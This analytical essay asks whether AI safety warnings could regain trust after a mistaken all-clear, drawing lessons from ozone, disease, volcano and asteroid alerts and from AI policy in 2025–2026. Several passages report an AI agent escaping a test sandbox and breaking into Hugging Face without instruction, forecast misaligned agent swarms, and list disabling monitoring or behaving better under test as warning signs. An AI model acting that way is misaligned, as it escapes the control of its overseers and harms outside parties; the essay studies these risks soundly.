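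Fewer than 40,000 health workers accepted the vaccine, or about 8%. The armed forces, which could require it, vaccinated about 450,000 people by mid-2003. Many hospitals refused to take part. The vaccine occasionally causes serious illness, and Congress didn't create a compensation scheme until April 2003. A few people died of heart attacks shortly after vaccination, although nobody showed that the vaccine was to blame. Health workers also had reason to wonder whether the threat was real, because nobody anywhere had smallpox and the government was then arguing for invading Iraq.

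The old all-clear seems to have had little to do with this, since hardly anyone thought Henderson had been wrong to declare victory. Still, the programme shows that a government can believe a warning, and spend heavily on it, without persuading the people who have to act. If AI safety researchers regained their grants after a reversal, engineers and companies might still reject costly precautions.

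### Does visible harm matter more than a warner's record?

The table compares the five fields. Its third column gives the date when the danger returned or important new evidence of it appeared, because researchers who are right to be calm have no reason to seek attention.

| Field | Alarm or effort fell | Danger or evidence returned | Substantial new money | Who carried the new message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
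| Ozone | 1979–84 | 1985 | 1986 | A British Antarctic team |
| Nuclear winter | 1986 | 2007 | 2017 | Several of the original scientists |
| Malaria | 1969 | Mid-1970s | After 2000 | The WHO and other agencies, then the Gates Foundation |
| Tuberculosis in New York | 1972 | 1979 | 1992–94 | City and federal health officials |
| Smallpox | 1972 | 1990s | 2001–02 | The White House and biodefence experts |

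Ozone and nuclear winter are the most useful fields to compare. In both, atmospheric scientists used simplified models, made frightening forecasts and then published milder ones within a few years. Ozone researchers could then show people a hole on a satellite map, while nuclear winter researchers could offer only better models. The nuclear winter researchers waited ten years for a large dedicated grant and 14 for Congress to ask for a study. This supports the idea that visible harm matters more than the track record of the people giving the warning.

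A field may be able to win back attention and money before the cause of the harm is proven. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had publicly tied the ozone hole to CFCs, and New York funded its response to tuberculosis while people were still arguing over whether to blame HIV, homelessness or the budget cuts.

Malaria is the main evidence against the idea, because its victims were visible for decades. They mostly lived in poor countries, while the money had to come from rich ones. Similarly, spending on tuberculosis in New York rose only after the disease threatened hospital staff and prison guards as well as its first patients. So the harm apparently has to reach people who control budgets, or people they care about. An AI system that cheated poor borrowers for years might do less to revive the field than one that shut down a stock exchange for an afternoon.

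Smallpox fits poorly for a different reason, since the money came without a single case of the disease. But the anthrax letters had just shown that somebody was willing to use a disease as a weapon. Harm from a related danger may be enough to bring in money, though it didn't persuade the nurses.

Whether an acceptable remedy existed explains these histories almost as well. Manufacturers could replace CFCs at a bearable cost, doctors could cure most tuberculosis, and bed nets were cheap. Nuclear winter researchers proposed remedies that included deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, which governments considered impractical or even dangerous. A smallpox vaccine was available, but many health workers thought it riskier than the threat. If this explanation is right, AI safety researchers who had declared alignment easy and then changed their minds would win more support by asking for a test that companies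 could afford than by asking for a halt to AI development, even with the same evidence.

A new messenger may also help. The British team that reported the ozone hole had not produced the Academy's forecasts, and the Gateses had no part in the failed malaria campaign. The later warnings about nuclear winter came mostly from the same scientists as before, who again faced the charge that they were really campaigning for disarmament. But the ozone team also had the most dramatic evidence and the Gateses had the most money, so it is hard to tell how much being new helped them.

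### How the choice of cases could mislead

These five histories probably make recovery look more likely than it is. All five fields got at least some attention back, which is why people have written about their return. A field that wrongly lowered its alarm and never recovered would be much harder to find, particularly if the harm hasn't happened yet. The five also don't include any field that was right to lower its alarm and had nothing more to warn about.

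None of the five cases closely matches AI safety researchers declaring alignment easy and being wrong. The ozone panels lowered an estimate without saying that the danger was over. Malaria experts had promised a victory they couldn't deliver. Politicians, rather than doctors, withdrew the money for tuberculosis, and the smallpox all-clear was right. Thompson and Schneider came closest to reassuring the public about their own subject, but nobody knows whether they were wrong, because there has been no nuclear war to test their claims. These histories can show that a field can survive a poor forecasting record, but not what happens to researchers who tell the public to stop worrying and are then proved wrong.

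The dates also involve some judgement. Money for malaria began to recover about 30 years after the campaign ended, but the word "eradication" took nearly 40 years to come back into use. Funding also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to credibility, as pandemic budgets did after 2009. New York would have had less to spend on tuberculosis in 1975 no matter what its doctors had said.

Visible harm might have looked more important with a different selection of cases. During the 1990s, scientists became less worried that the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. Then satellites recorded large ice shelves elsewhere in Antarctica breaking up within weeks, and scientists and policymakers began to take the danger more seriously again.

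## Would lawmakers and regulators believe AI warnings that had once been withdrawn?

Lawmakers and regulators would probably believe the warnings if an AI system had visibly misbehaved first. In 2025 the American and British governments turned away from AI safety, and the head of OpenAI told the US Senate that one kind of safety rule would be "disastrous". By the end of 2026 a senator was investigating OpenAI, and members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. But while officials and company leaders had become less concerned, most researchers had kept warning, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a field that had wrongly withdrawn its warnings.

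### What AI warnings had earned before 2025

One of the first prominent warnings from a modern AI company immediately met with suspicion. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. According to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the complaint of academic language specialists that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract the media. These critics were judging OpenAI's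 motives, since it had no history of false alarms.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages. One sceptic, the independent researcher Connor Leahy, had copied the model and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided to keep it private after talking to the company and other researchers. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. It added that it couldn't know about every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable.

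The GPT-2 all-clear was small and careful, but critics still bring up the original warning. In 2026 Anthropic released a model it had earlier held back as too dangerous. Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that "this routine is not even new" and reminded readers of GPT-2.

Governments took warnings about AI much more seriously in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Anthropic and Google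 DeepMind. By the end of the year Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments had each announced an AI safety institute.

Governments held summits and founded institutes before any AI system had caused a disaster, so they can evidently act on warnings alone. It helped that these measures were cheap and that ChatGPT had just shown millions of people how fast the technology was moving.

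Some people in the field thought this success had come too early. They expected dangerous AI to be more than ten years away and feared that the warnings would look silly by 2028. They also feared that politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed, and that the public would have stopped listening by the time the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the warnings foolish. Still others thought people would enjoy AI's benefits, see no catastrophe and conclude that the "doomers" had slowed down something harmless.

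In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a conference that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and no catastrophe followed. Soon afterwards, an advocate searched for false alarms and found no specific prediction of catastrophe that had already failed. The search consisted largely of a public appeal on Twitter to a mostly sympathetic audience, so it may well have missed some. But the best-known warnings allowed many years for their predictions to come true. In 2023, Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, which can't be proved wrong until 2043.

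The search did turn up some embarrassing proposals. A few organisations had wanted strict rules for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and had set the threshold so low that existing, harmless models already exceeded it. Voters who remember these proposals may mistake them for predictions of disaster.

### What governments and companies withdrew in 2025

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). More than 60 governments signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused (Semafor, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit*, 2025). Their refusal is limited evidence of indifference to safety, because the declaration called more broadly for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A spokesman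 for the British prime minister agreed with much of it but complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance (Newsday, 2025).

Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also said there that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to parliament (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)), he cited a report led by Bengio as warning that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said the country could not afford to ignore such risks. Kyle is unlikely to have cited one of the most prominent researchers if he had stopped believing them.

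The American change went further. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would test models under voluntary agreements and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The list did not include a model escaping human control, a risk that few people in 2025 would have called demonstrable.

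None of these officials said that the warnings of 2023 had proved false. Vance and Kyle talked about growth and opportunity. Lutnick questioned people's motives, complaining that they had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The cooling also followed a change of president, and American politicians were increasingly worried about losing a race with China. So the cry-wolf effect probably contributed little, although officials who had tired of the warnings would have had no need to say so.

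Altman changed his position even more visibly. In *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, Peter Wildeford recalls that in 2023 Altman had proposed an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he called it "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before release and said he didn't think the industry needed government technical standards (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

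Altman withdrew a policy proposal but did not announce that AI was safe, so his case differs from a field declaring alignment easy. His reversal still looks like opportunism, since he asked for regulation under a Democratic administration that favoured it and opposed it under a Republican one that didn't. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus took the reversal as proof that nobody should trust Altman, and asked why the US government still placed so much faith in him. If it did, the reversal did little to hurt his standing with officials, who preferred his new position. A field that declared alignment easy could expect the same indulgence at first, but what it asked of officials when it took the declaration back would be much less welcome.

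### How alarm returned in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his complaint that opinion had swung from exaggerated "doomerism" in 2023 and 2024 to a preoccupation with opportunity, although the world was now "considerably closer to real danger". In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws in software and that only about 40 chosen companies could use it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out that there was real evidence this time. Critics still called the warning a marketing ploy, according to Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision.'*

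In July OpenAI disclosed that during a security test an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, had escaped its closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reported that people were calling for new regulation within about a day. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, reported that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests.

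On 28 July AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

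In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with him and gave his own estimate of the risk in a post that reached more than 37 million views. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in with a letter to Altman. Three days later, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies had backed him.

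Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He argued that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Whether or not that was fair to the people who had wanted a pause, a reasonable listener should find this explanation the easiest to accept, because anyone can see that the models have changed.

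He took the risk of giving a timeframe, which most earlier warners had avoided. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was predicting a capability, not an attack, but that distinction is unlikely to help him much if September 2027 arrives without any such trouble, because critics will have a dated warning from a famous person to quote.

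### Did the incidents or the warnings persuade people?

The order of events suggests that incidents influence officials more than warnings do. Anthropic's April warning was based on thousands of real security flaws, but many people doubted it. The July break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet the White House responded within days. Hawley said that "new, disturbing evidence" led to his investigation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

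The warnings and the break-in are hard to separate, though, because each strengthened the other. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted that Hawley used recent warnings about extinction to support his inquiry. Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. His other reason, which did not depend on the break-in, was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. This was also the main concern of the employees' letter.

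Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that a warning could still attract attention by itself. He disclosed no new accident, and the science writer Philip Ball observed in Prospect magazine that people had been making the same claims for years. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball suggests that Coxon's posts may have been a final straw for a public already uneasy about AI. If so, the earlier incidents had probably made people more willing to listen, but nobody can test how people would have reacted to the same posts in June.

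Hawley had not needed much persuading to take AI warnings seriously again. Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) addresses him by name as one of the two senior members of the subcommittee that heard Altman's first appearance. Part of the apparent recovery of belief in 2026 was Hawley acting on a long-standing interest, now that he had a better occasion and, as chairman of a subcommittee, the power to use it.

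The break-in at Hugging Face proved that AI agents would attack a company nobody had told them to attack. Amodei went further and forecast that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. Officials needed some trust in researchers to accept that forecast, though not to accept that the break-in had happened. Amodei admitted that it would be easy to dismiss the incident as minor, or as one company's failure.

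The Senate hearing that Hawley held on 30 September divided in roughly this way. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his argument for making developers liable: "if you break it, you pay for it." That rule makes sense to anyone who believes the break-in happened, whatever they think about extinction. Slowing AI down is worthwhile only if the forecast is right, and the senators split over whether a slowdown would hand China the lead. After a false all-clear, lawmakers would probably still support measures like liability. A slowdown would be much harder to win support for, because the case for it depends on the judgement the all-clear had discredited.

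### How much came back?

By autumn, public concern was high. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Neither figure measures how much people trust AI safety researchers. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of their job, their electricity bill or what a chatbot said to their child. The Quinnipiac question is more relevant, but "somewhat concerned" could describe a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. These results also can't show how much opinion changed in 2026, because that would require answers to the same questions from before the incidents.

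The congressional elections in November are an even weaker measure. Democrats won both houses, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI had decided few races, but found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done poorly. That should matter to politicians, who had reason to fear the industry's money. Voters also rejected data centres in dozens of local ballots, but opponents complained mainly about bills, water and pollution, so these votes are very weak evidence of belief in extinction warnings.

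Legislation is the strongest evidence, since politicians have to back it publicly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress at the start of December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which is close to what Altman recommended in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. The SAFE AI Act, which one Republican supports, combines both responses from the Senate hearing. It would make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without instruction, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

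None of the three is law. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. Any bill would also need the signature of President Trump, whose administration spent 2025 removing what it saw as barriers to AI. Still, 19 months earlier the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee was attacking European-style rules, and the heads of AI companies agreed with him. That is a large change in a short time, and it came faster than most of the recoveries in other fields.

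Altman changed his position again in September 2026, when he called the administration's voluntary review of his company's next model a "productive process", as reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said this in an interview with Lutnick, who had reduced the safety institute's role the year before. Neither man's earlier position seems to have stopped him from taking part. However, Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing later that month, where senators could have asked him about the difference between his 2023 and 2025 testimony.

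### What the critics attack

The renewed warnings drew new attacks, mostly about who benefits from them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's proposals for legislation that November as "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself and keep out competitors. Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public, helped by films and novels about intelligent machines and by journalists who don't know how to question technologists. Natasha Lennard made a similar criticism of the warnings in The Intercept in September.

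Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people like Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. But he doubts that they know much about subjects outside their technical work, such as how a war between people and machines would go, and says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how AI would kill everyone. He also thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time.

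That last claim is doubtful, because investors evidently don't need to be frightened into funding AI. In May 2025, when the companies and the US government were talking mainly about opportunity, Senator Ted Cruz counted more than $1 trillion of new AI projects that year. Marcus's complaint about expertise is harder to answer, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone a good judge of how governments and armies would respond to it.

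The accusation of crying wolf does appear, most plainly in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. Jones says that technology leaders have been predicting mass unemployment and imminent disaster for years and that none of it has happened. But his examples of failed predictions include Bill Gates on the end of spam and Mark Zuckerberg on the metaverse, which have nothing to do with AI safety. He also soon turns to motives, and suspects a coming share sale or regulatory capture is behind the warnings. He thinks the exaggeration is harmful partly because rogue AI could help to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. When Marcus compares Mythos with GPT-2, he also uses the old warning mainly to suggest that the companies habitually manipulate the press.

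These are a handful of published critics, and the public may think differently. Their emphasis on motives fits the reaction to GPT-2, when there was no track record to attack. But past errors could still matter. Critics may say little about false alarms because they have few to cite, and an all-clear would give them more.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply to the charge about motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points to experts with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Several people have also risked their own money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. LeCun, the best-known scientist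 who isn't worried, has a commercial interest of his own, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Alexander's second argument is that today's company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate about superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get rival AI developers to cooperate on safety.

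This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, and it makes the cruder claims that his warnings are marketing hard to believe. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's claim, since a sincere person can still propose rules that suit his company. It doesn't make Altman more credible, because his recommendations changed when the government did. A listener who suspects the field of always raising the alarm could take 13 years of identical warnings as proof.

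Alexander's second argument, that these people have told the same story since before there was any money in it, would also be among the first he lost after a stand-down. If they had declared alignment easy in 2025 and returned to their warnings in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, he would have had to explain the timing of both reversals.

### Three kinds of speaker

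AI warnings come from researchers, company leaders and officials, and these groups behaved quite differently from one another in 2025. The researchers mostly kept warning. Bengio's report appeared at the start of the year, and that autumn Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a popular book predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Some optimists had left the field or lowered their estimates of the risk, but too few for officials to take it as a sign that the danger had passed.

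Because of this, governments that grew worried again in 2026 could turn to people whose position had not changed, and could present their own change as a response to events. Vance and Lutnick had never told the public that AI could not escape control, only that other things mattered more, so the Hugging Face break-in didn't prove them wrong about a fact. Researchers who had called alignment easy could not have made the same defense after the break-in.

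A real stand-down would also have changed the officials' position. In 2025 Kyle kept his institute's work going and cited Bengio to justify it. If Bengio and his colleagues had been saying the problem was under control, a minister looking for savings would have had a good reason to close the institute, and Congress would have had a good reason to leave AI alone. When the agents then broke into Hugging Face, those politicians could have blamed the researchers for their own inaction. That might even have made it easier for them to change course, since following bad advice is less embarrassing than ignoring good advice. But they would have had little reason to ask the same researchers what to do next.

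## How could an all-clear be given so that it can be taken back?

Researchers could lower the stated risk only for particular AI systems and for a limited time, and publish beforehand what would make them change their minds. Volcano and asteroid scientists adopted similar rules after public embarrassments in the 1980s and 1990s, and the rules seem to have helped. But those scientists have mostly withdrawn warnings rather than all-clears, and an asteroid's path is much easier to predict than the behaviour of an AI system that nobody has built yet.

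### Announce it, keep warning or lower the estimate?

If researchers came to believe alignment was easy, they could say so without conditions. This would do the most good if they were right, because companies could drop unnecessary precautions and talented people could move to other problems, as Garriga-Alonso wants. Journalists would also have no caveats to leave out. But the claim would cover every future system, so one serious failure would refute it.

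The field could instead keep warning regardless of what it found, but listeners would then learn nothing from its warnings. It would never have to take back an all-clear, though, and false alarms seem to have only a limited effect on whether people act on later warnings. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake might also consider some exaggeration justified.

This policy also depends on nobody noticing, but alignment researchers publish much of their work, so outsiders could see audit results improving while the warnings stayed the same. Leike has said openly that his worried memo of early 2025 has not held up well. If he had kept quiet and a colleague had leaked the better results, critics would have had good evidence that safety researchers exaggerate to protect their jobs.

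Astronomers discovered how easily people suspect secrecy. Early in 1999 Andrea Milani, of the University of Pisa, and his colleagues found that the asteroid 1999 AN10 had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth later in the 21st century. Milani asked other experts to check the work, then posted it on his website without announcing it. *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) recounts that Benny Peiser, who ran an internet forum on asteroids, found the paper and alleged a cover-up. Newspapers around the world picked up the story. If AI safety researchers hid good news about alignment, they would put nobody in danger, but their motives would look worse than Milani's, because they would have been profiting from the public's fear.

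Lowering the stated risk within a stated scope lets researchers report good news without claiming more than they know. But the message is complicated, somebody has to keep it up to date, and critics can say the researchers have left themselves a way out. If alignment is easy at every level of capability, this policy would keep unnecessary precautions in place for years. It is still the best of the three policies unless the field is almost certain, because a mistake about later systems wouldn't make the original statement false.

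### What went wrong at Mammoth Lakes

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in California on the edge of Long Valley Caldera, a huge volcanic crater. In May 1980 four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area, and the floor of the caldera rose by 25 centimetres. Two years later the US Geological Survey (USGS) decided to issue a "notice" of a possible volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three warning levels. Residents first heard about it from a newspaper, because the official message was still passing between the federal and state governments.

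People in Mammoth Lakes were furious about the 1982 volcano notice, and they grew angrier when no eruption followed. The Los Angeles Times article *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022) describes threatening messages in scientists' cars and signs telling geologists they were not welcome. Estate agents claimed sales had fallen by as much as half, and about 40% of residents reportedly left over the next two years. The United States was in a recession in 1982, so the notice probably wasn't the only cause.

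The all-clear was as badly handled as the warning. In 1984 the survey's headquarters replaced the three levels with a system in which it either issued a formal warning or didn't, and that summer it declared that an eruption was not an immediate threat. Earthquakes had become less frequent by then. But according to *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* in the Los Angeles Times, headquarters had not consulted the scientists who were studying the area, and a local politician, Gary Flynn, had led a vigorous lobbying campaign. The survey's director denied that the lobbying had swayed him. Many residents thought the survey had completely reversed itself, while one of its geophysicists said that "the geology hasn't really changed".

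The town even disguised its second road out, which the county and state had built for use in an eruption. The name on its small marker was "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop". Flynn took credit for the name and said a clearer one would only make people think about volcanoes.

The survey then spent 13 years looking for something better. *A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information* (Hill, 2002) gives most of the history in the table.

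| Period | Levels | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1984 | Notice, watch, warning | The lowest level caused disbelief and anger |
| 1984–91 | Warning or no warning | During unrest in 1989, a frustrated local official asked for guidance short of a full warning |
| 1991–97 | Five letters, E to A | Officials understood them, but the media and the public often didn't |
| From 1997 | Green, yellow, orange, red | The colours worked well during strong unrest in 1997–98 |

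Experts' silence about volcanic activity in California between 1984 and 1991 evidently didn't satisfy the people who had to plan for an emergency. In 1990 the New York Times ran the headline "Wrong Once, Experts Keep Quiet On Volcanic Activity in California", over an article that Sacramento State's *Predicting Hazards* assigns to students.

Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues (2002), in *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera*, define each alert colour by numerical criteria, such as how many earthquakes occur in a day and how fast the ground is moving. Green means there is no immediate risk of an eruption, over days to weeks, and the criteria apply only to a defined area. If unrest reaches yellow or orange and then subsides, the alert stays in force for a further 14 or 7 days, respectively. Volcanoes often go quiet for a few hours or days just before they erupt, so a lull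 may not mean safety.

By these criteria, the unrest would have reached yellow in May 1980 and January 1983. The notice that caused so much trouble came between those dates, in May 1982, so the later system would have put the town at green, and scientists would have telephoned local officials without issuing a public alert.

The evidence that the colour-coded alerts worked is encouraging but limited. Hill helped to design the system he was judging. Unrest in late 1997 nearly reached yellow, and no eruption has tested the higher levels. Other things may also have made the town more willing to listen. Hill spent years visiting, handing out leaflets and meeting officials. Residents kept feeling earthquakes, and volcanic carbon dioxide killed one person in 1998 and three in 2006.

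### How astronomers learned to withdraw a warning

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that the mile-wide asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in 2028. He said a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". Other astronomers took this to mean a chance of at least one in 1,000. Within hours, two scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that the chance was effectively zero, but Marsden refused to publish their correction. The next day, astronomers found 1990 photographs of the asteroid, which showed it would miss by nearly a million kilometres.

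In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) defended the announcement as "science working at its best", because his request for more observations had led people to the old photographs. Chapman disagrees. The data available before the announcement already ruled out a collision in 2028, so Marsden had made a mistake that a colleague could have caught. Publishing reversal conditions in advance would not have helped, because such conditions only prepare the public for new evidence. Outsiders would also need to check the calculations behind an AI all-clear before anyone announced it.

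In June 1999 astronomers meeting in Turin adopted the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 by its size and its chance of hitting Earth. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed a similar scale earlier in the decade without success. At the same meeting, Milani put up a covered slide about another asteroid with some chance of a collision. He asked his colleagues to agree on rules for announcing such findings before they saw the slide, and promised to follow them. When he uncovered it, the asteroid turned out to be too small and too unlikely to hit Earth to need special treatment. His colleagues could not have chosen the rules to suit the result, because they had not yet seen it.

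The scale didn't end the false alarms. In 2003 an asteroid rated only 1 made headlines for several days, and Time's *Apocalypse No* counted five earlier over-hyped warnings since 1997. This time Peiser attacked astronomers for seeking too much publicity. NASA Ames quotes him accusing an asteroid information centre of making "crying wolf" its "official policy". Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's asteroid programme, complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw it the next day.

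Binzel and his colleagues therefore reworded the scale. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* explains that levels 2 to 4 changed from describing asteroids "meriting concern" to those "meriting attention by astronomers". The calculations stayed the same. The new wording also stressed that further tracking would almost always bring the rating down to 0, so people could expect from the start that the warning would be withdrawn.

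The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a public test of these warning procedures. Astronomers discovered it on 27 December 2024. A month later its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1%, and because it was probably more than 50 metres wide, it reached level 3 on the Torino scale. The International Asteroid Warning Network, whose members include observatories and space agencies, had agreed years earlier to notify the United Nations at 1%, and now did so for the first time outside an exercise (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*).

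The network also told its members, in a presentation in early February, that the chance would probably fall below 0.1% but could rise above 20% first (IAWN, 2025). NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while two European centres working independently got 2.8% and 2.3%. Two days later NASA's estimate was below 1%. On 24 February the network sent the all-clear to the people it had warned, giving the chance as 0.004%.

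Borzych calls this generally a public relations success and says most news reports were factual. He was reviewing the NASA office he worked for, and nobody seems to have measured whether public trust rose or fell. Still, astronomers raised and withdrew an alarm within a month with far less ridicule than in 1998. It helped that they could calculate the probability from the laws of motion and settle the question with more observations, neither of which researchers could do for an AI all-clear.

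### What an AI all-clear could look like

The following statement is an illustration. No panel has issued it, and the numbers are invented.

> This statement is valid for six months. The panel estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that, in this period, one of the models listed below will kill 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Members' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and are judgements based on audits, incident reports and monitored use. The estimate applies only while developers keep their present monitoring, and it does not cover later models, models used only inside companies, or deliberate misuse of AI. The panel gives no reassurance about any model whose work human experts cannot check. The panel will suspend the estimate within seven days, and publish a new one or explain why the old one still holds, if any of these things happens: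 (1) a listed model or a successor breaks into an outside system, or disables its monitoring, without being told to; (2) researchers find that such a model behaves substantially better when it recognises a test; or (3) a developer weakens its monitoring or denies the panel access.

The statement lists models by name because anybody can check a list, while experts argue about levels of capability. It doesn't cover systems that people can't supervise. Transformer quotes Amodei's view that misalignment is especially likely to appear as AI systems become more powerful than humans. Testing models that haven't reached that point can't rule this out.

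The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the probability. A risk of 1 in 1,000 every six months adds up to about 2% over ten years, which few people would call an all-clear if the harm were human extinction. The panel should still give a number, since LeClerc and Joslyn's students made better decisions with one, and a range, since officials who admit uncertainty lose less trust if they are wrong. But it shouldn't pretend to have calculated either. Hill and colleagues attached no probabilities to their colours, because nobody had recorded what happened before earlier eruptions at Long Valley. During later unrest, USGS's *Volcano Watch Long Valley another hotspot* roughly estimated that one in six such events worldwide ends in an eruption. Alignment researchers don't have even a rough figure like this, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

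The volcano alerts drop to a lower level unless a scientist extends them. For AI, it would be safer for the reassurance to expire instead. The panel would then have to keep finding evidence to renew it, and could let it lapse without anyone admitting a mistake. Six months may be too long between renewals, given that Anthropic released new models in May, September and November 2025.

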